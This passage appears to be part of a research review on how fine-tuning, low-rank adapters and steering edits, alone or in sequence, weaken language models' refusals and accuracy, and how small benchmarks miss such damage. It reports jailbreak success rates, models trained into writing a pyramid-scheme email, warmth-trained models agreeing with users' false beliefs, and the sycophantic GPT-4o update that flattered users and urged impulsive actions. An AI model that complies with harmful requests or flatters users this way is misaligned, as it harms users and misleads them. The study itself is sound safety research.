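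Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a model to refuse takes more examples than restoring refusal in a damaged one. They trained a Llama base model on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones, and it still complied with 34.3% of StrongREJECT requests. However, their test included disguised requests, and the ordinary examples would have pushed the model toward complying. A proper comparison would give the same ten examples to a damaged model and to one that never learned to refuse.

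Even if the refusals are only hidden, a model that answers three quarters of harmful requests is unsafe until someone repairs it, and a developer who hasn't noticed the problem won't repair it. The word "erosion" fits the adapter on Llama, where attack success rose from 2.4% to 44.8% as the training data grew, but it doesn't fit a collapse after 100 examples.

### How far this applies to alignment edits

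The sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to alignment edits. Many such edits use a few hundred examples and a small adapter, which puts them closer to the 2.4% than to the 44.8%. The effect on refusals also depends on the content of the training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on grade-school mathematics weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Roh and colleagues found the opposite in one of their audio models, where fine-tuning on written questions and answers lowered jailbreak success from 7.7% to 2.1%.

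The first-token explanation is more useful to developers as a guide to risk. An edit should be riskier the more it changes how replies begin. Training a model to sound eager and friendly would then be riskier than training it to admit uncertainty, even with the same number of examples and the same rank. The obedient persona and Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector both fit this prediction, but it still needs a direct test with edits to tone and honesty.

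Steering is harder to compare. A vector added at a middle layer passes through all the late layers and affects the first token, so it could break refusals in the same place, as Zhong and Li's compliant persona seemed to do. But Goyal and Daumé's steered models still refused most plain harmful requests and failed mainly on jailbreaks, whereas benign fine-tuning often made models answer plain harmful requests. This suggests that moderate steering either does a milder form of the same damage or works partly through another mechanism, such as making disguised requests look harmless to the model.

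## What happens when alignment edits follow one another

Most experiments so far test a single edit to a finished model, but developers usually make more than one. They may teach a model to resist a new jailbreak, later make it less prone to refuse harmless questions, and then adapt it to a customer's documents. Each change starts from weights that earlier changes have altered, so an edit's effects on the original model can be a poor guide to its effects after several other changes.

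One reason is that damage doesn't simply add up. Suppose a model is at its best on some old skill, and let H be the curvature of the loss on that skill. For two small edits Δ₁ and Δ₂,

increase in loss ≈ ½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

Testing each edit separately measures only the first two terms. Two identical edits together do four times the damage of one, rather than twice, and two exactly opposite edits cancel.

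The outcome therefore depends on whether the edits serve the same goal, serve conflicting goals, or are separated by training on ordinary tasks.

### Three rounds of refusal training

Safety teams often alternate between searching for jailbreaks and training the model to refuse them. Mou and colleagues imitated this by dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and adding one group per round. They used refusal training with low-rank adapters and, for comparison, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on all the weights. The table gives percentages.

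| Model | Training | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, refusal training | WildJailbreak success | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 |
| | | MMLU | 54.48 | 54.06 | 53.54 | 53.70 |
| | full, DPO | WildJailbreak success | 18.30 | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 |
| | | MMLU | 54.48 | 53.26 | 52.87 | 44.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, refusal training | WildJailbreak success | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 |
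| | | MMLU | 70.43 | 70.18 | 70.00 | 69.83 |
| | full, DPO | WildJailbreak success | 40.05 | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 |
| | | MMLU | 70.43 | 70.15 | 70.17 | 69.75 |

With the adapters, jailbreaks succeeded less often after every round, and capability losses hardly accumulated. Llama's MATH-500 score started and ended at 45.8%. Its rating for open-ended conversation fell each round, from 7.43 to 7.39, 7.22 and 7.16 out of 10, but that rating comes from only 80 test dialogues.

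The fall to 44.65% on MMLU under full training is weak evidence in favour of low rank, because the two runs differ in training method as well as in rank, and Qwen shows no such fall. Repeating the edits may not be the cause either, since a single round of full DPO on all the safety data had lowered Llama's MMLU score much further. Over-refusal probably explains much of this drop too, because the three-round model scored slightly higher than the original in mathematics.

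Splitting the data into rounds seems to have made the models somewhat less safe. After three rounds, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more than three times as often on Llama, and nearly twice as often on Qwen, as after one round of adapter training on all the data. Perhaps the later rounds partly overwrote the earlier ones. Retesting the first group of jailbreaks after the third round would show whether they did, but Mou and colleagues report only overall rates. They also chose the jailbreaks in advance, and acknowledge that real attackers would invent new ones in response to each patch.

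These results are encouraging for a developer who keeps adding refusals of new jailbreaks. But every round pushed the model toward refusal, so over-refusal is the side effect most likely to build up, and no dedicated test measured it.

### When more refusal training produces fewer refusals

Repeating a goal can also backfire. In DPO, each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and training widens the gap

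ln P(preferred) − ln P(rejected)

Training can increase the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected one's while both probabilities fall. Suppose a model gives the preferred reply 60% of the time, the rejected one 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If training lowers the first two figures to 30% and 3%, the preferred reply goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. But the model now gives some other reply 67% of the time.

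Preference training can make the preferred reply less likely and other replies more likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is harmless if the other replies mean much the same as the preferred one, but they may mean the opposite.

They showed this with two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A refusal counted as better than an answer, and if both replies were of the same kind, a separate scoring model chose between them. The training was meant only to make the models refuse more, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on new prompts. For example, Llama had twice declined to write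 an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before the training, but wrote it afterwards.

The training pairs caused the problem. The models already refused so often that more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, and training made one refusal less likely relative to the other.

The mathematics is clearest when a reply is a single token. The model gives each token z a score W_z · h, where h is the last activation and W_z is a vector belonging to that token. To widen the gap, training pushes h along W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. For any other token z, apart from a term that is the same for all of them,

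change in ln P(z) ∝ W_z · (W₊ − W₋)

If the two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one token's vector from the other's cancels much of what they share. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it 3.14. Training therefore pushes the model mostly in directions unrelated to "No", and the vector for "Yes" may lie partly along one of them.

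Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no", so the shift toward "Yes" was temporary in this simple setting.

A similarity score derived for longer replies is H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊, where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the last-layer activations over the preferred and rejected replies. The higher the training pairs scored, the more probability the preferred replies lost. When the score was adjusted for length, the highest-scoring pairs tended to be those in which both replies were refusals or both were harmful answers.

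Training on pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, both from other models, did not reduce refusals. That run used one fifth of the original learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. But training at the original rate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores also avoided this reduction, although that left fewer than 20 pairs. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, reduced refusals just as the full dataset had.

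Displacement is a particular risk when edits follow one another. The better the earlier safety training worked, the more often the model writes two refusals, and these are the pairs that cause displacement in the next round. Mou and colleagues paired each safe reply with an unsafe one, which may be why their DPO rounds kept improving safety. Ordinary refusal training avoids the problem because it raises the probability of the refusal directly. Razin and colleagues don't mention adapters in their training details, so their results can't show whether a low rank would limit displacement.

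### Truthfulness against refusal

Two desirable goals can conflict. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) examined how making a model more truthful affects its refusals. They trained a rank-1 adapter to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give false answers to TruthfulQA questions, turned the adapter into a steering vector for hallucination, and steered the model away from hallucination. They measured attack success on StrongREJECT and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

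| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Steering at strengths up to −2 had little effect, even on truthfulness. At −3, accuracy was 5.8 points above its starting level, but the model answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests in one set and two fifths in the other. No strength in the table clearly improved truthfulness without weakening refusals. Two published methods for making models more truthful also made attacks on this model succeed more often. One strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and the other applies a direction learned by an autoencoder.

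Mahmoud and colleagues explain the conflict by shared attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and computed

influence = (fall in ln P of the wrong answer) − (fall in ln P of the right answer)

A positive value means the head supports the wrong answer. They did the same with refusals and harmful replies and found that many heads supported both hallucination and refusal. When they intervened on the 20 heads with the most overlap, attack success rose sharply. But they had chosen those heads partly because the heads supported refusal, so disabling them should weaken refusal whatever else the heads do. A comparison with heads that support refusal but not hallucination would be more informative.

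A simpler explanation is that the reversed vector makes the model more likely to answer questions of any kind. Siu and colleagues' vectors against hallucination partly jailbroke the same family of models, which is consistent with both explanations. The conflict may also depend on how the developer reduces hallucination. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against hallucination during fine-tuning, the models refused more often than they did after the same fine-tuning without steering.

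Reducing over-refusal conflicts even more directly with refusal training. Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal made jailbreaks more successful, and *Safety Offset Learning* reports a similar effect from fine-tuning. Three Llama and Qwen models learned a willingness to answer from harmless requests alone, but it carried over to harmful ones.

A developer could easily end up in a cycle of adding refusals, correcting the over-refusal, and adding refusals again. Each of these experiments tested only one such edit on a model that already had safety training. None then restored the refusals and checked whether truthfulness or helpfulness had survived, so they can't show whether the cycle would reach a good balance between refusal and helpfulness or weaken both.

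### Safety training first or last

Between alignment edits, many models also go through training unrelated to alignment. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the resulting loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting. In their setup, a company safety-trains a model and then fine-tunes it on a customer's data. Fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, sentiment classification or programming raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and including harmful examples in the customer's data raised it further.

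The second stage trains the model to reduce only its loss on the customer's task. Nothing penalises a rise in the loss on the safety examples, so whatever the model learned last should have an advantage over what it learned earlier.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, compared training a model on a safety task before a capability task with the reverse order. They used the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. The three safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, and replying gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark. The three capability tasks were sets of science and commonsense questions. They trained the model on each of the nine pairs of safety and capability tasks in both orders, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the first task after training on the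 second.

In all nine comparisons, the model's score dropped more on the safety task than on the capability task. The average drop was about 18 points for a safety task trained first and about 4 points for a capability task trained first. Accuracy on the bias questions fell from 98% to 51% after the model was trained on one of the commonsense sets. When the order was reversed, the commonsense score fell 17 points.

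The comparison is somewhat biased against the safety tasks, because accuracy on them started above 90% and had more room to fall. On one commonsense set with yes-or-no answers, accuracy started at 61%, only 11 points above guessing. None of the safety tasks involved refusing requests. The question-and-answer format may also have affected the results, because the model forgot much less of the dialogue task than of the other two safety tasks.

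Ung and colleagues looked for the cause in the curvature of the loss after the first task. If ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction and Δθ the change in the weights during the second task, then approximately

increase in loss on the first task ≤ ½ρ‖Δθ‖²

Toxicity and bias training ended with much higher curvature than the capability tasks. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though across only six tasks. The bound on forgetting also depends on how far the weights move, and a higher learning rate on the second task did cause more forgetting.

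The losses also differed between groups of people. When the model was trained on each of the three capability tasks after toxicity training, it forgot the most on statements about Muslims. In the worst case, that loss was 10 points larger than the average.

### Three ordinary tasks in every order

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured refusals over a longer sequence of fine-tuning tasks. They trained the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Python code, summaries of German texts and science questions, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own rank-16 adapter, which they merged into the weights before the next task. After each task, they sent the model 240 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the attack success rate, which was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama before the first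 task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, after task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Llama, after task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
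| science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |

Every chain weakened the model's refusals. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.2% after the first task, 29.7% after the second and 33.5% after the third. Mistral's went from 52.1% to 64.3%, 70.8% and 68.7%. The first task caused most of the average increase in both models, so a test after one round of training would have caught most of it.

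Such a test could be badly misleading for a particular task. Science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first and by 13 or 22 points when they came last, but code raised it by 25 points as the first task and lowered it by 3 or 14 points as the last. Both models ended with the weakest refusals when science came last and the strongest when code did, and repeating the Mistral runs with a different random seed gave the same ranking.

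Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't explain why code at the end should help. The model may have recovered some refusals. After a long stretch of completing code, it may also have replied to harmful requests with useless text, which the classifier would count as safe.

The damage also occurs when every round trains on the same task. In another experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained a separate adapter on each in turn. Llama's attack success rate ended at about 29%, almost the same as after a single round on all 5,000. Mistral's ended near 70%, compared with 59% after the single round. Splitting the training into more rounds may therefore do more damage on some models, though each figure comes from one run.

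The models also became more willing to answer harmless requests. Llama had refused 72.4% of a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and after three tasks it refused 12.3% on average. This is more consistent with a general shift towards answering than with a specific loss of the ability to recognise harm. A developer who planned to correct over-refusal might therefore find that ordinary training had already corrected it, while also doing some of the damage to safety. Gemma-2-9B's safety declined much less. Its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%, depending on the order of the tasks.

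In the two studies of order, Ung and colleagues changed when safety training took place, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always started from models that already had it and changed only the order of later training. Together, the results suggest putting safety training last when possible and otherwise testing refusals after every step. Another option is replay, which mixes safety examples into the later training.

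### Low-rank and steering edits in sequence

Some studies have tested low-rank adapters in sequence, both for repeated refusal training and for ordinary tasks. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only rank 16, and Mou and colleagues compared their three adapter rounds with a different training method, so it is unclear whether a lower rank protects earlier edits better than a higher one. None of these studies trained adapters for conflicting goals in successive rounds.

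None of them applied several steering edits in sequence either, although the arithmetic gives some guidance. If two vectors act at the same layer, the activation becomes

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

and it makes no difference which the developer added first. This is an advantage over training, where order clearly matters. However, the combined push can take the model out of the range in which its text stays coherent, even if each vector is safe by itself. Two vectors of equal length at right angles give a total push about 1.4 times as long as either, and two that point the same way give one twice as long. If the vectors act at different layers, the later one meets activations that the earlier one has already changed, so strengths chosen separately may no longer suit.

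Fine-tuning between steering edits can also change the directions used for steering. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the refusal direction after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. Its cosine similarity with the original, averaged over three of the task orders, was 0.89 on Llama and 0.74 on Mistral. A developer who kept using the old vector would therefore be steering roughly 27 degrees away from the current direction on Llama and 43 degrees away on Mistral. Calculating a new vector may not always help. Removing the new direction still eliminated 65% of refusals on Llama. Mistral by then refused only 15% of the harmful requests in this test, and removing its new direction made it refuse slightly more.

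## Whether the usual tests would notice the damage

An edit can damage a model without much changing the developer's test results. Developers usually run a few capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and perhaps try a few hundred plain harmful requests. These tests can easily miss a change, because some are too small to show it and others don't cover the behaviour that changed.

### An audit of preventative steering

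Chen and Arditi favoured preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores, but they did not test refusals. Tang and colleagues did, using three safety benchmarks on three models. Adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning cut attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 points, an unintended improvement. MMLU and coherence scores did not reflect this change, and they would not have reflected a weakening of refusals either.

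Even the stability of MMLU scores is less certain than it looks. Tang and colleagues state that scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, but they report a range of 58.0% to 62.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4.9 points. Both figures can be right only if the range combines the sycophancy and hallucination series, which they don't say. In that case, the choice of training data must also have shifted Llama's score, because two series that each span at most 2.1 points can't cover 4.9 points unless there is a gap between them. Their results suggest that steering added little damage, but they give no MMLU scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much damage fine-tuning had already done.

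The safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, preventative steering against sycophancy left attack success on HarmBench at 48%, lowered the StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61% and raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%. Depending on the benchmark, a developer would have seen no change, a small improvement or serious damage. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose by 3.7 points while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. With hallucination steering on Qwen2.5-14B, few HarmBench attacks still succeeded, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at 37% to 43%.

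Some of these differences are probably noise. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, and Llama went from complying with 17 of them to about 13. The rise on Qwen2.5-14B is 34 prompts, which is too many for the choice of prompts to explain. But Tang and colleagues trained each model only once at each strength and give no confidence intervals, so another training run might have produced a different pattern.

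### How small a change a test can detect

The questions in a test are a sample of all those a developer could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the typical size of this variation is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error is about 0.4 points for a model that scores 70% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, and about 9 points for one that scores 50% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so a model that scores 50% on AIME could have a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 32% to 68%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged eight attempts at each problem, which reduces the random variation in the model's answers but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

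Comparing two models is more precise than this suggests, because both answer the same questions. If f is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and the models are about equally good, then

standard error of the difference ≈ √(f/N)

If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of MMLU questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.27 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that treating the two scores as independent would overstate this error by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case. A researcher who made this mistake would dismiss some real losses as noise.

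Their own test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If an edit did no harm, each of these questions is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. This test can detect a large loss even on AIME. When Huang and colleagues' full refusal training cut the number of problems s1.1-32B solved from 12 to four, the model must have lost between eight and 12 problems and gained between none and four. A model that had got no worse would produce a result this lopsided between 0.4% and 3.8% of the time, depending on the exact split.

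On large tests, the method can detect very small drops in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues studied ways to make models cheaper to run, and one of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. About 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and about 1,040 from wrong to right, an imbalance that chance would produce less than once in 50,000 tries. Some changes in individual answers are harmless, though. When the researchers ran the original model again, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% did with different software or hardware.

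Tests of refusal are usually much smaller. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would do this with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or nearly 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate that high. For n requests without a failure, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n. After Guo and colleagues repaired their damaged models with a few safety examples, the attack success rate on 330 requests was zero, which still allows a true rate of about 0.9%. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks.

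### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval based on the number of prompts also leaves out random variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with low-rank adapters on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They tested every resulting model on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

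Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share of requests answered ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of this variation came from the testing, because the models' output was partly random. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times, its score generally varied more between tests than the original model's did. A developer who measures this noise only on the original model may therefore underestimate it for the edited one.

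This doesn't cast doubt on large effects, such as the 39-to-85-point drops that Tang and colleagues found. But it makes their 3.7-point rise on Llama hard to interpret, although attack success rates near 10% normally vary less than rates near 80%. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the rise is consistent, and adapters take little enough compute to make that practical.

### Setting a tolerated loss in advance

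Researchers often report that an edit caused no significant drop in a score. In an ordinary significance test, a drop is significant only if chance would rarely produce one so large when nothing had changed. With few enough questions, almost no drop will be significant. For example, one of Goyal and Daumé's steering methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 0.55 to 0.48. The change was not significant, but that is poor evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

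*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a different procedure for such claims. Before running the test, the developer decides how large a loss would be acceptable, then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change and accepts the edit only if every value in the interval is better than that loss. The table applies this procedure to invented results, where the acceptable loss is one point and 10% of answers are assumed to have changed between right and wrong.

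| Questions | Observed change | 95% interval | Significant drop | Loss shown to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.3 | −2.3 to +1.7 | no | no |
| 14,042 | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 | no | yes |
| 50,000 | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | yes | yes |

The first two edits produced the same observed drop, which is not statistically significant in either case, but only the larger test shows that the loss is tolerable. The edit in the last row almost certainly did some harm, but less than the developer had decided to accept.

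The limit is meaningful only if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could easily pick one that the edit happens to meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, used this kind of test with a limit of seven points in either direction, and all five intervals fell inside it. But the researchers adopted the limit at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing their main results, so they call the finding exploratory.

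Few researchers seem to set a limit on acceptable loss, at least in work on compressing models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 16 sources that claimed compression did little or no damage. None had set a limit in advance, and 10 attached no number to the claim. Claims that an alignment edit leaves capabilities "almost untouched" are equally hard to judge without a limit. A researcher who has not set one can instead report the smallest limit the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. That limit would be 2.3 points for the first row of the table and 0.8 points for the second, and readers could compare these with their own standards.

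The same approach works for refusals, but it takes more prompts than many researchers use. To show that a model answers fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests, a developer needs to test about 300 of them with no failures. If the model answers any of them, the test needs to be larger.

Adding benchmarks catches more kinds of damage but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine the results into an overall judgement. One of their methods pools all the questions, which works best when the damage is widespread, and another uses the largest drop on any single test. The second suits alignment edits better. If a developer pooled 100 harmful requests with MMLU, 30 new harmful answers would go unnoticed among the 1,400 or so MMLU answers that changed in either direction.

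### Losses hidden behind gains

A precise average can still hide large changes. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before and after an edit may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost ten and gained ten others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that gains don't cancel such losses, because remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. So they compared models question by question on 12 benchmarks.

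Guessing complicates the count, because a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one looks like a forgotten fact. If a model has accuracy a before training and a′ after it, and each question has k options, guessing should produce apparent losses on a share of questions equal to

(1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1)

and equally many apparent gains. With 70% accuracy both times and four options, that is 3% of the questions each way. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount from the losses and from the gains.

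The table compares s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues used, with its original Qwen chat model. The numbers are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Subject | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 7.7 | 9.1 | +1.4 |
| General knowledge | 5.7 | 13.1 | +7.4 |
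| Mathematics | 6.6 | 11.5 | +4.9 |
| Liberal arts | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 |
| Culture | 12.1 | 5.7 | −6.4 |

The training seems to have helped slightly overall, but the model got worse at culture, a category with one test on sports and one on film recommendations. The contrast was greater when Harmon and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version. Overall, losses were 10.8% and gains were 11.4%, but for culture, losses were 25.3% and gains were 3.9%. The researchers had to prompt the two versions differently, which may explain part of that gap.

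Some of these losses are due to chance rather than forgetting. Harmon and colleagues let the models choose their words partly at random, so even an unedited model would have got some questions right in one run and wrong in the next. Kübler and colleagues found that about 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's results on a difficult version of MMLU changed between runs, even though they used less randomness. Roughly equal losses and gains, as in the liberal arts row, may therefore mean very little, but the imbalance in culture is harder to explain by chance. The noise may be smaller in larger models. In a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues believe training had barely changed, losses and gains were only 1.3% and 1.4%.

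A developer could separate forgetting from noise by running the original model twice and counting how many answers change without any edit. The same answer-by-answer comparison would be useful for refusals, because a model's attack success rate could stay at 5% while it stopped answering requests for insults and started answering requests for weapons.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

A model marked wrong on a question it used to get right may still be able to answer it. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on programming sometimes put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring software had trouble finding them. Refusals cause a similar problem, and probably explain much of the collapse in Llama's MMLU score after full refusal training.

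Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to measure what models would have answered if they had not refused. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 29 concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had given to the possible answers at the first token of its reply, and calculated the average answer these implied. They scored it against the survey average for the country:

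score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average|/(length of the answer scale)

On the sensitive questions, the implied answers behind refusals scored 0.718 and the answers models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly blocks this knowledge and doesn't erase it. They could also move the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by steering along a refusal direction, and removing that direction made the model give the answer it had already encoded.

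The difference between the two scores is tiny, at 0.028 on a four-point scale. Models also refused some questions more than others, so the comparison may partly reflect which questions were easier. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores did not replicate on the added questions. The more modest conclusion, that a refusal doesn't mean the model is ignorant, requires only that the implied answers be about as good as the spoken ones.

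Results from successive training stages of OLMo-32B, an open model, support this conclusion. Its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised training to 18.6% after direct preference optimisation and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give scored 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages. A benchmark that counted refusals as errors would have recorded a large loss of knowledge, even though the remaining answers were no worse. But some failures were real gaps, since models readily answered most questions about gender equality and their answers differed from the survey results.

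Developers can avoid some of this confusion by counting wrong answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately. On multiple-choice tests, they can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, although Zahraei and colleagues warn that relabelling the options changes the result for individual questions. The developer needs to correct over-refusal if the knowledge is still there, but otherwise reducing refusals will only produce more wrong answers.

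### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Capability tests can also miss damage when the model answers every question. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made an alignment edit that a developer might want. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained four open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten conversations using rank-8 adapters. They also trained GPT-4o on them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the weights.

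The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused plain harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only these tests would have approved four of the five models.

The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes than the originals when they answered questions in their own words. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 points in their summary, which is more than any of these averages. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, which the warm models were more likely to agree with.

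Other explanations fit the results less well. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

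This is good evidence that a low-rank edit to tone can harm accuracy while MMLU scores stay flat, but a developer would have seen the damage on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two other well-known tests, by using open-ended answers. The damage may not have shown up on MMLU because the model answers with only a letter, which leaves it little room to please the user. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

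Edits may be riskier when they change how replies begin. Warmth training presumably does this, but it didn't weaken refusals of AdvBench's requests, perhaps because the training data deliberately included refusals. AdvBench also uses plain requests, which are an easier test than jailbreaks. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models more susceptible to jailbreaks, which a developer who relied on AdvBench would also have missed.

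### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar failure in a model already in public use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

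OpenAI made its updates through a new round of post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This one combined several changes, including a reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update wasn't a low-rank edit, the case can't show how much damage an adapter or a steering vector does. It is relevant because OpenAI had far more extensive tests than most developers and still released the model.

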